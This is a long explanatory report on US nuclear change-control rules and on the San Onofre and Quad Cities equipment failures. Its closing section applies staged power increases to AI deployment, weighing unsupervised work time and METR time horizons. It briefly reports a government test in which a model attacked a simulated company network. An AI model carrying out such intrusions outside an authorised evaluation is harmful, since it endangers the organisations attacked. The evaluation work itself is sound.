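The rule does not define how large a minimal increase is. According to an NRC record of the ACRS's comments, the NRC's staff gave a figure for radiation doses in 1999. A calculated dose may rise by up to a tenth of the gap between its current value and the regulatory limit, as long as it stays within a guideline reviewers use for that kind of accident.

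Suppose, with invented figures, that the limit is 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose), the guideline is 12 and the present calculation gives 5. A tenth of the gap is

0.1 × (25 − 5) = 2 rem.

A slower valve that raised the calculated dose to 6.5 rem would pass, but one that raised it to 8 rem would need a license amendment, even though 8 rem is well below both the limit and the guideline.

Frequencies and likelihoods are more open to argument. An inspector who had used the rule told the Inspector General's investigators that the phrase needed a specific value, because two people could read it and reach different conclusions.

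The eighth question concerns calculation methods. A company may change part of a method if the results are essentially the same or err on the safe side. An NRC record of comments on the industry's guidance gives a simple example, in which engineers move a program from a mainframe to a workstation and the results differ by less than 1 percent. Switching to a different method requires an amendment, even if the results agree closely, unless the NRC has already approved that method for the intended application.

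### San Onofre's new steam generators

Southern California Edison ran two pressurized-water reactors at San Onofre, on the coast between Los Angeles and San Diego. Each had two steam generators, in which hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils the water around them. By 2001 the original generators were deteriorating, and in 2004 Edison ordered four new ones from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan. Edison expected the project to cost about $680 million.

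Industry and media publications described the new generators as "like-for-like" replacements, which to an engineer means identical. They had the same height and upper diameter as the old ones, but each had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350 and weighed 23.6 tons more. The tubes were made of a different alloy, and Mitsubishi had redesigned the bars that stop them from vibrating.

Edison told the NRC in June 2006 that it planned to make the replacement under section 50.59. It obtained amendments for some technical specifications, including those on tube inspection, but not for the design as a whole. Of the 65 plants with steam generators, 53 had replaced them under 50.59 since 1989 and six had replaced them after an amendment, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014).

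Edison's screening sent only three items to full evaluation. All three were methods of calculation, so its engineers answered "N/A" to the first seven questions and "no" to the eighth. One item was a switch from ANSYS to ABAQUS, both computer programs for stress analysis. Edison argued that test results from the two programs agreed to within 1 percent, and treated the switch as a change to part of a method. NRC inspectors later decided that Edison had adopted a different method, so it should have checked whether the NRC had approved ABAQUS for this use.

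Three NRC inspectors looked at the evaluation in 2009, as one of 35 items in a routine inspection, and found no problems. The inspector assigned to it was on roughly his second inspection of this type and recalled spending two or three days on the package.

Edison itself had been worried about Mitsubishi's design work. The NRC's inspection report, *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2012), describes an audit in November 2004 and a follow-up in 2005 that led Edison to impose extra oversight. Two more audits still found faults, and Edison lifted the oversight only in May 2006. It started Unit 2 with its new generators in April 2010 and Unit 3 in February 2011.

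### The leak of January 31, 2012

After 11 months of operation, one tube in Unit 3 began to leak. Radiation monitors detected it, and the operators shut the reactor down. Edison estimated that a member of the public could have received at most about 0.00005 millirem, a two-millionth of the annual limit.

The other tubes were much more worrying. A steam generator tube separates radioactive reactor water from steam that leaves the containment, so a rupture can let radioactivity out. Inspectors found that more than 100 tubes in Unit 3 had worn significantly by rubbing against their neighbors. When technicians pressurized the worst ones, eight failed, so they might also have failed in some accidents. The NRC called the loss of strength "a serious safety issue".

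Unit 2, already shut down for refueling, had run for a whole fuel cycle. Only two of its tubes showed the same kind of wear, although others had worn against the bars that hold the supports in place. Edison plugged 1,317 tubes in the two units, many as a precaution, according to a figure cited by Fairewinds (2012), a consultancy critical of the plant. That was about 3 percent of all the tubes in the two units.

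### Why the tubes hit each other

The tubes are bent like upside-down U's and nested in rows. Near the top, most of the water has boiled, and a fast mixture of steam and droplets flows across the bends. If a tube moves slightly, it changes the flow around its neighbors, which makes them move, and their motion affects the first tube. At low speeds this motion dies away. Above a critical speed, the flow adds energy faster than friction and the surrounding fluid can remove it, so the tubes swing wider and wider until they hit something. Engineers call this fluid-elastic instability. It starts at a lower speed if the supports hold the tubes loosely, or if there is little liquid around to damp the motion.

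Flat anti-vibration bars run between the rows of tubes. They block a tube from swinging sideways, out of the plane of its U, but if it moves within that plane, it slides along the bars and only friction holds it back. Designers in the United States and Japan had guarded against sideways instability, which is more likely, and assumed that this would also prevent the in-plane kind. San Onofre was the first nuclear plant known to have suffered in-plane instability.

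It was possible because the bars did not press on the tubes hard enough and Mitsubishi's computer model had underestimated how fast the steam moved around the bends. The real margin was much smaller than the calculated one. The NRC's inspectors thought that changes in manufacturing might have left wider gaps between bars and tubes in Unit 3, which could explain why Unit 2 was in better condition. But steam conditions were similar in both units, and the inspectors concluded that Unit 2 was susceptible too.

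### Restarting at 70 percent power

In March 2012, the NRC sent Edison a confirmatory action letter, the same kind of letter it had used at Seabrook. Edison agreed to keep both units shut down until the NRC accepted its plans to prevent further damage. That October, Edison proposed to run Unit 2 at up to 70 percent power for up to 150 days, then inspect the tubes again.

Less power means less steam and slower flow, so the proposal addressed a direct cause of the instability. Unit 2's record also suggested that its tubes wore slowly. But Edison had to calculate how much margin it would gain, and existing methods could not fully predict this type of instability. *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, the NRC staff's account (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015), states that a tube can fail within days or months once instability damages it. An inspection after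 150 days might have come too late if the calculations were wrong again.

Edison also faced a legal difficulty. The technical specifications required the tubes to keep their strength during normal operation, and the license allowed normal operation up to 100 percent power. In December 2012, NRC staff asked how Edison's evidence met that requirement. Edison had voluntarily promised to hold Unit 2 to 70 percent power, but in April 2013 it applied for a license amendment that would impose that limit.

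Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, had argued since June 2012 that the whole restart process was in effect a license amendment, which would give the public the right to ask for a hearing. A licensing board agreed on May 13, 2013 (LBP-13-07). On June 7, Edison announced that it would close both reactors permanently. Its letter to the NRC gave no reason, so we can't tell from the timing alone how much the ruling mattered. The commissioners later vacated the decision as moot, and the legal question remained unsettled, as it had at Shoreham.

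NRC staff continued to defend the letter. They argued that a confirmatory action letter only brings a plant back into compliance with its existing license, and that an approval becomes an amendment if it gives the company more authority or changes the license's terms. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) warned that companies would be less willing to accept such letters if each could lead to a hearing. That concern is fair for ordinary repairs but applies less well to San Onofre, where Edison wanted to restart a reactor without first showing that its tubes were sound at the power its license allowed.

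### Would a license review have caught the fault?

Friends of the Earth also argued that Edison had violated section 50.59 by installing the generators without an amendment, according to an NRC account of the group's petition. The practical question is whether a review before installation would have prevented the failure.

Dapas and colleagues thought the argument over 50.59 was beside the point. The rule only determines who must approve a change. A company is supposed to establish beforehand, under its quality assurance program, that the design works. Edison and Mitsubishi did not know about the flaw, so they could not have mentioned it in their answers. The NRC cited Edison for failing to verify the design and rated the finding white for Unit 3, the same color as the later cable findings at Vogtle. It rated the finding green, one step lower, for Unit 2 because no tube there had leaked.

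The officials who had overseen San Onofre were less sure. The former head of the NRC's regional office told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that the generators were "basically unlicensable". He thought reviewers would have noticed that Mitsubishi's design allowed steam to fill up to 95 percent of the volume in parts of the generator, when no other plant exceeded 90 percent. His former deputy also believed the NRC would have rejected the design. But the official who had run reactor regulation in Washington said that 50.59 would not stop a company from buying bad equipment, and that the NRC's job was to protect the public, which had not been harmed.

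The Inspector General did not decide whether Edison had needed an amendment. The investigators found that the NRC missed an opportunity in 2009, when its inspectors overlooked weaknesses that agency specialists later saw. At least 14 changes in calculation methods appeared in the updated FSAR but not in Edison's screening. Nobody could tell afterward whether any of them had required approval, because the records were incomplete and the plant had closed.

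The inquiry also questioned how the NRC had dealt with the ABAQUS switch after the leak. The NRC's *Inspection Team Follow-up Report* of November 2012 accepted the new program because the NRC had approved its use at other plants for "similar" applications, although the wording in the rule is "intended" applications. The report recorded only a minor violation, for poor documentation. The regional office later pointed to an approval for pipe calculations at a Texas plant, but two of the agency's specialists still thought the inspectors should not have closed the matter.

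A more awkward problem is that a rule comparing changes with a document gives a company more freedom where the document is less detailed. An NRC inspector found that the FSAR had never described how engineers calculated steam flow in the original generators. A company can't depart from a method that the FSAR doesn't describe, so the eighth question did not apply to the model that had failed, which was the most important calculation in the project.

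An amendment review probably would not have revealed the instability. The industry did not yet know that it could happen in this form, and the NRC's review guidance was vague about tube vibration. A good reviewer might still have asked why the design lay outside everyone else's experience, and could have found the error in the model that way. After the leak, an NRC engineer ran an independent model of the generators and found inconsistencies with Mitsubishi's results. The NRC could have done this before installation, but an amendment review would not necessarily have included it.

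NRC staff concluded in 2015 that the rule was adequate even for large components, but they planned guidance asking reviewers and inspectors to check whether a new steam generator resembled designs that had already worked. If it did not, reviewers could examine the calculations in detail. San Onofre's generators would likely have failed that first check.

The staff also saw nothing wrong with designing a replacement to avoid an amendment. They argued that the plant remains adequately safe if the change meets the criteria. That holds only if the evaluation is correct, but the company has a financial reason to prefer answers that avoid a review.

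### How small changes add up

In 1999, the ACRS was also concerned that the staff had not adequately justified the 10 percent allowance for doses or explained how they would manage a series of small increases.

The difficulty comes from the starting point. When a company evaluates a change, it compares the result with the FSAR as updated, including its own earlier changes under 50.59. In the example above, the calculated dose was 5 rem and the limit was 25. If each new change uses its full allowance, the calculation goes

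5 → 7 → 8.8 → 10.4 → 11.9 rem.

No single step needs the NRC's approval, but after four steps the dose has more than doubled. A company that proposed the whole increase at once would need an amendment. The guideline of 12 rem stops the next full step, but not every question has a numerical limit like this. The rule also does not require the company to apply the eight questions to all its past changes together.

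The updated FSAR is supposed to record the accumulated changes. Companies submit updates every two years, and NRC project managers are supposed to review them within 90 days. Of the 21 latest submissions in two branches of the agency, the Inspector General's staff found that managers had reviewed five on time and nine after more than a year. Edison had submitted six updates over ten years, and the NRC had records of only two reviews. A former regional official said that during the 2012 inspection, his staff noticed that many changes made to San Onofre's steam generators over 25 years had never been added to the FSAR.

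The rule's overall record is better than San Onofre suggests. A 12-year NRC review of the process found 138 violations or other faults, all of low safety significance. But inspectors examine only samples and mostly judge one change at a time, so a low count is weaker evidence about the combined effect of thousands of changes.

### Alternatives introduced in 2026

As of July 9, 2026, the NRC had not amended the text of 50.59 during its broader revision of the licensing rules. But an NRC guide that took effect on June 11 accepts an NEI method based on risk estimates as an alternative to the eight criteria for deciding which changes need permission, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*.

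Plants licensed under the new Part 53 will have their own criteria. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the rules, a company will need approval for a change that causes more than a minimal decrease in defense in depth, the use of several independent layers of protection. Section 50.59 has no separate question about this, so a company could remove a backup and still argue that no analyzed accident had become much more likely or severe. Under the Part 53 criterion, it would have to account for the lost layer.

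## What went wrong when old plants were run above their original power?

A company needs a license amendment to run a reactor above its rated power. The NRC's *Generic Guidelines for Extended Power Uprate Testing Programs* (2006) distinguishes three kinds of power increase, called uprates. The smallest adds less than 2 percent and relies on a more accurate calculation of the reactor's heat output, which lets the company run closer to the power its safety analysis already assumes. A "stretch" uprate adds up to about 7 percent, mostly through changes to instrument settings. An extended power uprate adds up to about 20 percent and usually needs major new equipment, such as turbine parts, pumps, generators or transformers.

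A reactor can be uprated more than once. In 2017 the two reactors at Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, received their fourth uprate, which was of the smallest kind and raised their power from 3,951 to 4,016 MWt, according to the NRC's *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station, Units 2 and 3* (2017). Together, the four uprates raised their power by about 22 percent from the original 3,293 MWt.

An extended uprate changes the steam flow most. A boiling-water reactor that produces 20 percent more heat boils roughly 20 percent more water, but the steam pipes to the turbine usually stay the same size. At the same pressure, the steam must then travel about 20 percent faster. At Quad Cities, in Illinois, the faster steam repeatedly broke the same component.

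### Four rounds of damage

On December 21, 2001, the NRC allowed Exelon to raise the thermal power of each of the two boiling-water reactors it ran at Quad Cities by 17.8 percent, from 2,511 to 2,957 MWt. According to an NRC record of the ACRS's advice, Exelon and the NRC's staff had earlier uprates at Monticello, Hatch and Duane Arnold to guide them.

The steam dryer broke. It is a large steel structure at the top of the reactor vessel that removes water droplets from the steam. The plant does not need the dryer to prevent or control an accident, so it is not classed as safety equipment, but it must stay intact.

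Unit 2 was the first to raise its power. According to the NRC's special inspection report (2003), the crew tested the reactor at higher power from March 6 to 14, 2002, and reached 95.8 percent of the new limit. They sampled the steam weekly for moisture, a sign of how well the dryer is working, and measured a steady 0.03 percent. Moisture had been as high as 0.2 percent in earlier years, but workers had just added perforated plates to improve the dryer. In late May the staff switched to monthly samples.

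On June 8 the reactor's power, pressure and water level began to change unexpectedly, and the moisture in the steam had risen to 0.30 percent. On June 20 it reached 0.74 percent, and the operators cut power to the old limit. They ran the reactor for another three weeks, until they noticed large differences in flow between the steam lines. A cover plate on the dryer had broken up, and pieces had traveled through the pipes as far as a turbine valve.

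| Date | Unit | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2002 | 2 | A quarter-inch cover plate breaks | Half-inch plates with stronger welds |
| May–June 2003 | 2 | Cracks about 90 inches long in the dryer's outer hood; internal braces break | One-inch hood plates and extra stiffening |
| October–November 2003 | 1 | The hood cracks and a piece breaks off; vibration also damages a relief valve | Repairs to the dryer and valve |
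| March 2004 | 2 | New cracks in the repaired dryer | More repairs, then new dryers for both units in 2005 |

The missing piece from Unit 1 was half an inch thick and measured about 6.5 by 9 inches. Exelon never found it. Marks on a pump impeller suggested that it had passed through the pump, and Exelon concluded that it had settled at the bottom of the reactor vessel. The company restarted the reactor without recovering the piece. The NRC (2004) thought it very unlikely that loose parts would prevent a safe shutdown.

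The repairs failed partly because engineers kept misidentifying the vibration. After the first break, they blamed a vibration of about 180 cycles per second (Hz) that matched the cover plate's natural frequency. They made the plate thicker to change that frequency but did not study the rest of the dryer in detail. After the second break, they blamed vibration below 50 Hz and stiffened the hood to raise its natural frequency from 24 to 67 Hz. NRC inspectors expected this repair to prevent more fatigue cracks in the hood at least until the next refueling. At that refueling, after about eight months at the higher power, Exelon found many new cracks in the dryer, according to the NRC's *Summary of Telephone Conference with Exelon on Quad Cities Unit 2* (2004).

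The staff also had trouble interpreting the warnings. On May 1, 2003, a sample from Unit 2 gave a moisture reading of 0.317 percent. The chemists decided radioactive antimony, stirred up by a recent scram, had distorted it. They were partly right, because the reading fell to 0.16 percent the next day. But that was still about five times the normal level, and moisture soon began to rise. Site engineers then judged that the dryer could stay in service, assuming that the 2002 problem had come back and that the stronger cover plates would keep large pieces from breaking off. Exelon's corporate engineers suspected a new kind of failure and thought loose pieces were becoming more likely. The two groups talked many times before the company approved the evaluation, but the inspectors found that nobody had explored the disagreement.

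Exelon set a moisture limit of 0.35 percent, at which operators would reduce power, and they followed it. Exelon had no limit on how quickly the moisture could rise.

### Why the load jumped

The vibration came from some distance away from the dryer. Safety and relief valves sit on short pipes, called standpipes, that branch off the main steam lines. While a valve is closed, its standpipe is a dead end with steam rushing past the opening. In Nuclear Engineering International's *Upgrading & Uprating* (2010), John Hosler of the Electric Power Research Institute compared this to blowing across a Coke bottle.

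Two frequencies matter. As steam passes the opening, it sheds small whirlpools, or vortices, at a frequency of

f = St × U/d,

where U is the steam's speed, d is the standpipe's inner diameter and St, the Strouhal number, is a constant of about 0.4 for openings like these. The steam inside the standpipe also has a natural frequency, roughly

f = c/4L,

where c is the speed of sound in the steam and L is the standpipe's length. The vortex frequency rises with the steam's speed, but the pipe's frequency stays the same.

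Hambric and colleagues give the dimensions in a paper in symposium proceedings published by the NRC (2006). The standpipes at Quad Cities were 0.146 meters across. The steam moved at 52 meters per second at the old full power and 61 at the new one. With a Strouhal number of 0.39, the vortex frequencies are

0.39 × 52/0.146 ≈ 139 Hz

0.39 × 61/0.146 ≈ 163 Hz.

Sound travels at about 488 meters per second in this steam. The measured tones imply standpipes about 0.8 meters long, which have a natural frequency of

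488/(4 × 0.8) ≈ 153 Hz.

The uprate therefore raised the vortex frequency past the pipe's natural frequency. By this calculation, the two are equal at a steam speed of about 57 meters per second, 10 percent above the speed before the uprate.

Near that point, the sound wave in the standpipe strengthens the vortices, which strengthen the sound. The vortices and the sound can synchronize over a range of flow speeds, so the resonance begins before their frequencies match exactly. On one Unit 2 valve, a tone near 150 Hz first appeared when the plant was generating about 740 megawatts of electricity (MWe), just below its old full output of 790 MWe. The tone grew strongly up to 930 MWe. Years of running at the old limit had therefore exposed the plant only to the weak early stage of the resonance.

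Exelon put pressure sensors on Unit 2's replacement dryer and measured the effect directly. Four sensors on the hood recorded these peaks, in units that show how strongly the pressure fluctuates at one frequency:

| Sensor | At 790 MWe (psi²/Hz) | At 930 MWe (psi²/Hz) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | 0.012 | 0.220 | 18.3 times |
| P12 | 0.020 | 0.300 | 15.0 times |
| P20 | 0.025 | 0.160 | 6.4 times |
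| P21 | 0.090 | 0.650 | 7.2 times |

For ordinary turbulence, this measure grows with the fourth power of the steam's speed, so an 18 percent increase in speed should have multiplied it by 1.18⁴, or about 1.94. The pressure swings grow as the square root of the measure, so turbulence would have made them about 1.4 times as large, but the tones became 2.5 to 4.3 times as large. The loudest was about 168 decibels, above the roughly 165 decibels at which most window glass breaks.

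The sound traveled back along the steam lines and struck the part of the dryer facing their openings. Hambric and colleagues calculate that about 5 percent of the sound power passes from a steam line into the vessel at 50 Hz and about 34 percent at 150 Hz, so the standpipes' tone carried well through the rest of the system.

By June 2004 the NRC had approved extended uprates for 11 boiling-water reactors, and seven of them had run without major problems. The Quad Cities reactors had the fastest steam in the country relative to the speed of sound, according to an NRC record of a consultant's analysis. Exelon's similar reactors at Dresden had narrower standpipes, 0.117 meters across, and their valves resonated at about 78 percent of the old full power, so raising power above the old limit took the steam further from that resonance. A load like this can peak at an intermediate power and then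 fall, so a low load at one hold point does not guarantee that the load stayed low on the way there.

### What Exelon and the NRC did not measure

Exelon attributed the failures to "a lack of industry experience and knowledge of flow-induced vibration dryer failures". The Union of Concerned Scientists (2004), a group critical of the NRC's oversight, quoted this explanation and called the uprate an experiment in which Exelon raised the power to find out what would happen.

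Engineers already understood the physics, although the industry lacked experience of dryers failing this way. A 1986 article had described flow-induced vibration in safety relief valves, and in 1999 Samir Ziada and a colleague published a chart for predicting when a closed side pipe will resonate. Ziada (2008) reports in *Flow-Excited Acoustic Resonance in Industry* that the tones at Quad Cities began about where the chart predicted. An engineer with the chart and the plant's dimensions could have seen the danger before the uprate, but could not have used them to tell how strong the tones would be or whether the dryer would survive them.

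Because the dryer was not safety equipment, Exelon did not have to inspect it visually before the uprate, so the NRC's inspectors could not tell whether it was already cracked. The NRC admitted in 2004 that it and the plants' owners had paid less attention to such components when preparing for higher power. Industry representatives pointed out that some dryers had cracked early in their plants' lives, without any uprate. Not every crack can be blamed on higher power, then, but those early cracks don't explain why stronger parts kept breaking within months at Quad Cities.

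The test program also relied on the wrong measurement, moisture, which rises only after the dryer has begun to fail. Metal fatigue takes many cycles of bending. A plate vibrating at 150 Hz goes through about 13 million cycles a day, so Unit 2 had time for more than a billion between the end of testing in March 2002 and the first bad moisture reading in June. Damage could not be expected to appear during a nine-day ascent. To find the problem during testing, Exelon would have had to measure the pressure on the dryer and calculate whether the metal could withstand it for years.

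The safety classification was also misleading because the same vibration was damaging the relief valves, which are safety equipment. The new dryers installed in 2005 could withstand the tones but did not stop them. In January 2006 Exelon found several damaged relief valves at both units. The valves' springs would still have opened them at high pressure, but operators could no longer rely on opening them on command.

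Exelon finally dealt with the source of the vibration by attaching small side pipes filled with sound-absorbing material to the standpipes. Shortening or widening the standpipes would have exposed workers to too much radiation. The side pipes lowered each standpipe's natural frequency, so the resonance occurred at a lower power, where the steam carries less energy and the material could damp the remaining vibration. Exelon's engineers report in *Quad Cities Unit 2 Main Steam Line Acoustic Source Identification* that vibration at the full uprated power fell below its level at the original power.

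### Small steps with a limit at each frequency

Because of the failures, companies began to measure the load on the dryer as they raised power above the old limit, usually with strain gauges on the outside of the steam lines. A pressure wave inside a pipe makes the pipe swell and shrink very slightly. The pipe also bends and shakes for other reasons, so engineers place four gauges around it and average their readings, which cancels most of the other motion. They then enter the pipe pressures into computer models that estimate the load on the dryer and the stress in its metal.

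Engineers start from the stress that the metal can withstand indefinitely and calculate a limit curve, which gives the largest acceptable pressure fluctuation at each frequency. There are usually two curves, called Level 1 and Level 2 like the startup criteria. The Level 1 curve corresponds to the fatigue limit, and if a peak crosses it, the operators must return to a lower power. The Level 2 curve is commonly set at 80 percent of that stress, and crossing it stops the ascent while engineers investigate. Because the limit applies at each frequency, a single growing tone will exceed it even if the average fluctuation is still acceptable.

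The NRC wrote this method into the license of Vermont Yankee, a boiling-water reactor owned by Entergy. On March 2, 2006, it allowed an increase from 1,593 to 1,912 MWt, according to the NRC's *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Station Approved Power Uprate Application Information* and its amendment record. The license required Entergy to compare the steam-line pressures with limits set in advance, and to pause the increase for 24 hours at 105, 110 and 115 percent of the plant's original power. Entergy then had to send its evaluation to the NRC, and could not raise power further until 96 hours after the agency confirmed receiving it.

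This gave the NRC more influence than it later had at Vogtle, but Entergy could continue raising power without the agency's sign-off if the 96 hours passed without an objection. Specialists had a chance to intervene, and a slow review could not hold up the plant indefinitely.

The steps were necessary even though Entergy's measurements at the old power had shown no sign of a resonating valve. Quad Cities had also run for years without obvious trouble. Vermont Yankee's steam would speed up from 42 to 51 meters per second, and measurements at the lower speed could not rule out a resonance somewhere in between.

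At Browns Ferry, in Alabama, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) planned a similar increase for a reactor that had been shut down since 1985. TVA's *Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant (BFN)* (2005) proposed steps of no more than 5 percent above the current limit, with staff evaluating the measurements before each further increase. The full uprate, from 3,293 to 3,952 MWt, was not approved until 2017. At Peach Bottom, which received its extended uprate in 2014, Exelon installed new dryers and put instruments directly on one of them.

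By a rough calculation, turbulence alone should raise the spectral peaks by about 22 percent with each 5 percent step, since 1.05⁴ ≈ 1.22. The fastest-growing peak at Quad Cities rose 18.3 times over an 18 percent increase, or about 2.4 times per step if it grew evenly. Staff watching that peak would probably have known after one step that something other than turbulence was involved. But small steps alone would not have helped in 2002, because the crew had no instrument that could detect the peak.

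The method still relies on a chain of models to estimate the stress in a weld inside the vessel from the strain in a pipe, so Hambric and colleagues also recommend inspecting the dryer regularly. Sekerak (2008) reports in *Potential Adverse Flow Effects at Nuclear Power Plants* that the NRC also revised its guidance on vibration in new and uprated reactors.

### Which startup tests must a company repeat?

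An uprated plant has already been through a startup program, but at a lower power. Standard Review Plan 14.2.1, the NRC guidance that defines the three kinds of uprate, calls for the company to list every original test run at 80 percent of the old full power or above, along with any lower-power test whose result the uprate would invalidate. The company should then repeat each test or justify leaving it out. It should also raise power in increments, with holds above the old limit, and have a plan in case the plant does not respond as predicted.

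The predictions should use realistic values, not the deliberately pessimistic ones found in accident analyses. This requirement is useful because a plant can behave strangely and still do better than a very pessimistic prediction.

The main dispute was over two tests at high power: a sudden loss of the generator's electrical load and the closing of all the main steam isolation valves. Both normally scram the reactor and stress equipment, and similar events may happen later by accident, so owners saw little reason to cause them deliberately. Exelon proposed skipping both tests at Quad Cities and Dresden. NRC staff told the ACRS in December 2001 that they had resolved the issue, according to an NRC transcript.

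In March 2003 the NRC approved General Electric's standard method for uprates that keep the reactor's pressure constant, but refused to grant a blanket exemption from these tests. Each company had to make its own case for skipping them. For Browns Ferry, TVA argued that its modifications were not the first of their kind and created no new dependencies between systems. After two calls with NRC staff in February 2005, it rewrote its case to follow a draft of the new guidance. In its own screening, TVA found that changes to the feedwater and condensate pumps, the isolation valves and the turbine controls all affected how the plant would respond to a sudden disturbance, and so needed a fuller explanation.

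Under the final guidance, a company can justify skipping a test with evidence such as experience at similar plants, computer models and large remaining safety margins. It may also argue that the test's risks outweigh its benefits, but this cannot be its only reason. Reviewers must consider the value of finding a hidden fault, such as Susquehanna's misleading switch labels, during a test, when the crew is prepared for trouble.

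Neither violent test would likely have prevented the dryer failures at Quad Cities. Both tests are short and cut off the steam flow, whereas the dryers failed after weeks or months of steady flow. The companies and the NRC were arguing about how the plant would respond to sudden events, but the fault appeared during ordinary operation.

### Faster reviews

Companies are planning many more uprates, and Executive Order 14300 directs the NRC to review them faster. NEI's *Process Improvements for Power Uprate Reviews* describes meetings between the industry and NRC staff in December 2025. The staff proposed to finish reviewing an extended uprate within 12 months. They would sort the technical subjects in each application by how much review each was likely to need. Companies could also combine related requests in one application, or submit them in sequence so that the reviews overlap. NEI expects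 these changes to bring uprates into service years earlier.

NRC staff also expected that the ACRS would not need to review most applications, although it might look at the first ones and any with unusual features.

Sorting subjects this way makes sense if reviewers can tell in advance which ones are dangerous. After Quad Cities, they know to ask about dryers and standpipes, and the limit curves give them a tested way to check them. But in 2001 a similar sorting would almost certainly have put the dryer in the category needing the least attention, since it was not safety equipment and three earlier uprates seemed to be good precedents. The application was unusual in the speed of its steam, but nobody had yet recognized that as a reason to look more closely.

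## Which quantity of an AI deployment could play the part of reactor power?

The main quantity that a nuclear plant operator raises in steps is reactor power. A company deploying an AI system could raise several quantities, such as the number of users or the time the system works before anyone checks the result, and none of them is obviously the equivalent of reactor power.

These systems run on a model, a program that gets its abilities from training on huge amounts of data. An agent is a model that takes many actions in a row toward a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a payment account.

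### What makes power a good choice

The NRC takes power for granted in its startup guidance and gives no general tests for choosing a controlled quantity. The history of the plants suggests five:

1. Staff can measure it continuously.
2. The hazard rises with it in a known way.
3. Staff can lower it fast, and the hazard falls with it.
4. The system at one step is the same system at the next.
5. Engineers can predict the effects of a step before they take it.

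Even reactor power does not meet the requirements perfectly. Decay heat remains after a scram, the load on the steam dryers at Quad Cities jumped instead of rising smoothly, and the hottest part of the 2005 Arkansas core ran 10 percent above prediction. But these were exceptions to relationships that engineers otherwise understood well.

The fourth test is easy to overlook because a reactor at 75 percent power is the same machine that ran at 50 percent. When an owner changes the machine, for example by using a new type of fuel, the old results may no longer apply. AI developers replace their models every few months, so results from an earlier model may not apply to the current one.

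### Seven candidates

The ratings in this table are inferences from the nuclear tests, not any regulator's or developer's scheme. They assume the developer runs the model on its own computers.

| Quantity | Continuous measurement | Known link to hazard | Fast to lower | Same system at the next step | Predictable effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users or tasks | Yes | For small, frequent harms | Yes | Yes, but the tasks may change | For familiar tasks |
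| Length of unsupervised work | Yes | Rough | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Permissions | Yes, as a list | Rough order, no unit | Yes, for future actions | Mostly | Partly |
| Agents running together | Yes | No | Yes | Doubtful | Poorly |
| Share of an organization's work | Poor | Partial | No | Doubtful | Poorly |
| Access tier | Yes | Partial | Yes | Only if model and safeguards stay fixed | Partly |
| Capability or training compute | Compute only, during training | Weak | Only by returning to an older model | No | Poorly |

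### Users and tasks

A developer that hosts a model can count every request and turn users away within seconds. For small, frequent harms, the risk is also easy to calculate from the number of tasks. If one task in 100,000 goes badly wrong, the chance of at least one failure in a day is about 0.1 percent at 100 tasks a day and about 9.5 percent at 10,000.

A company can also use a clean record at one volume to estimate the most failures it should expect at the next. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of completing n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. After 1,000 clean tasks, the company can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.3 percent, but at 10,000 tasks a day that rate would still allow up to 30 failures a day on average.

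The calculation works only if the new tasks resemble the old ones and fail independently. New users bring new requests, and a few of those users will be attackers looking for a weak spot. Copies of the same model also make the same mistakes, as four protection channels running the same program do, so failures may happen together.

Volume of use is a poor guide to the risk of rare, severe harms. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra attack a simulated company network. The quickest successful run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A single customer could afford that, so even a small deployment could pose a threat that has no equivalent in a reactor that has only ever run at 1 percent power.

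### Time without supervision

The length of unsupervised work is the time or number of actions between human checks. A timer can measure and enforce it. The hazard should rise as this length increases, though nobody has a formula for how much. An early mistake has longer to spread before anyone notices it.

Clock time is an unreliable measure of how much an agent does, though. Anthropic offers a fast mode for its Claude models that generates output up to 2.5 times as quickly (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so an agent could do far more work in the same unsupervised hour. A limit on the number of actions would partly solve this.

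People could easily confuse this quantity with the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation organization METR. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. The horizon measures how difficult the work is. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

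METR measures the time horizon by paying professionals to do the tasks, running each agent on each task six times, and fitting a curve to the successes and failures. This takes at least one or two weeks, so nobody can monitor the horizon in real time.

The readings are also imprecise for the best models. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by early March that forecast already seemed much too low.

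ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double was much more stable, which helps forecasters but not someone deciding whether a particular agent has passed a limit.

Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always raise difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely changes across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. If a company set its hold points at each tenfold increase in task length, the step from 3 to 30 minutes would therefore add very little difficulty, while the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours would add a lot.

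Success on test tasks also doesn't reliably carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google reported from inside their own companies. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the reported task lengths. The extrapolation itself may account for some of that gap, but the gap is too large to ignore.

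Even an exact 50 percent horizon would make a bad operating limit, because the agent would fail half the tasks of that length. METR does not report a 99 percent horizon, and measuring one would require many more tasks. A company might use the published figures to choose a cautious starting point, then count the actions its own agents take between checks.

### Permissions and groups of agents

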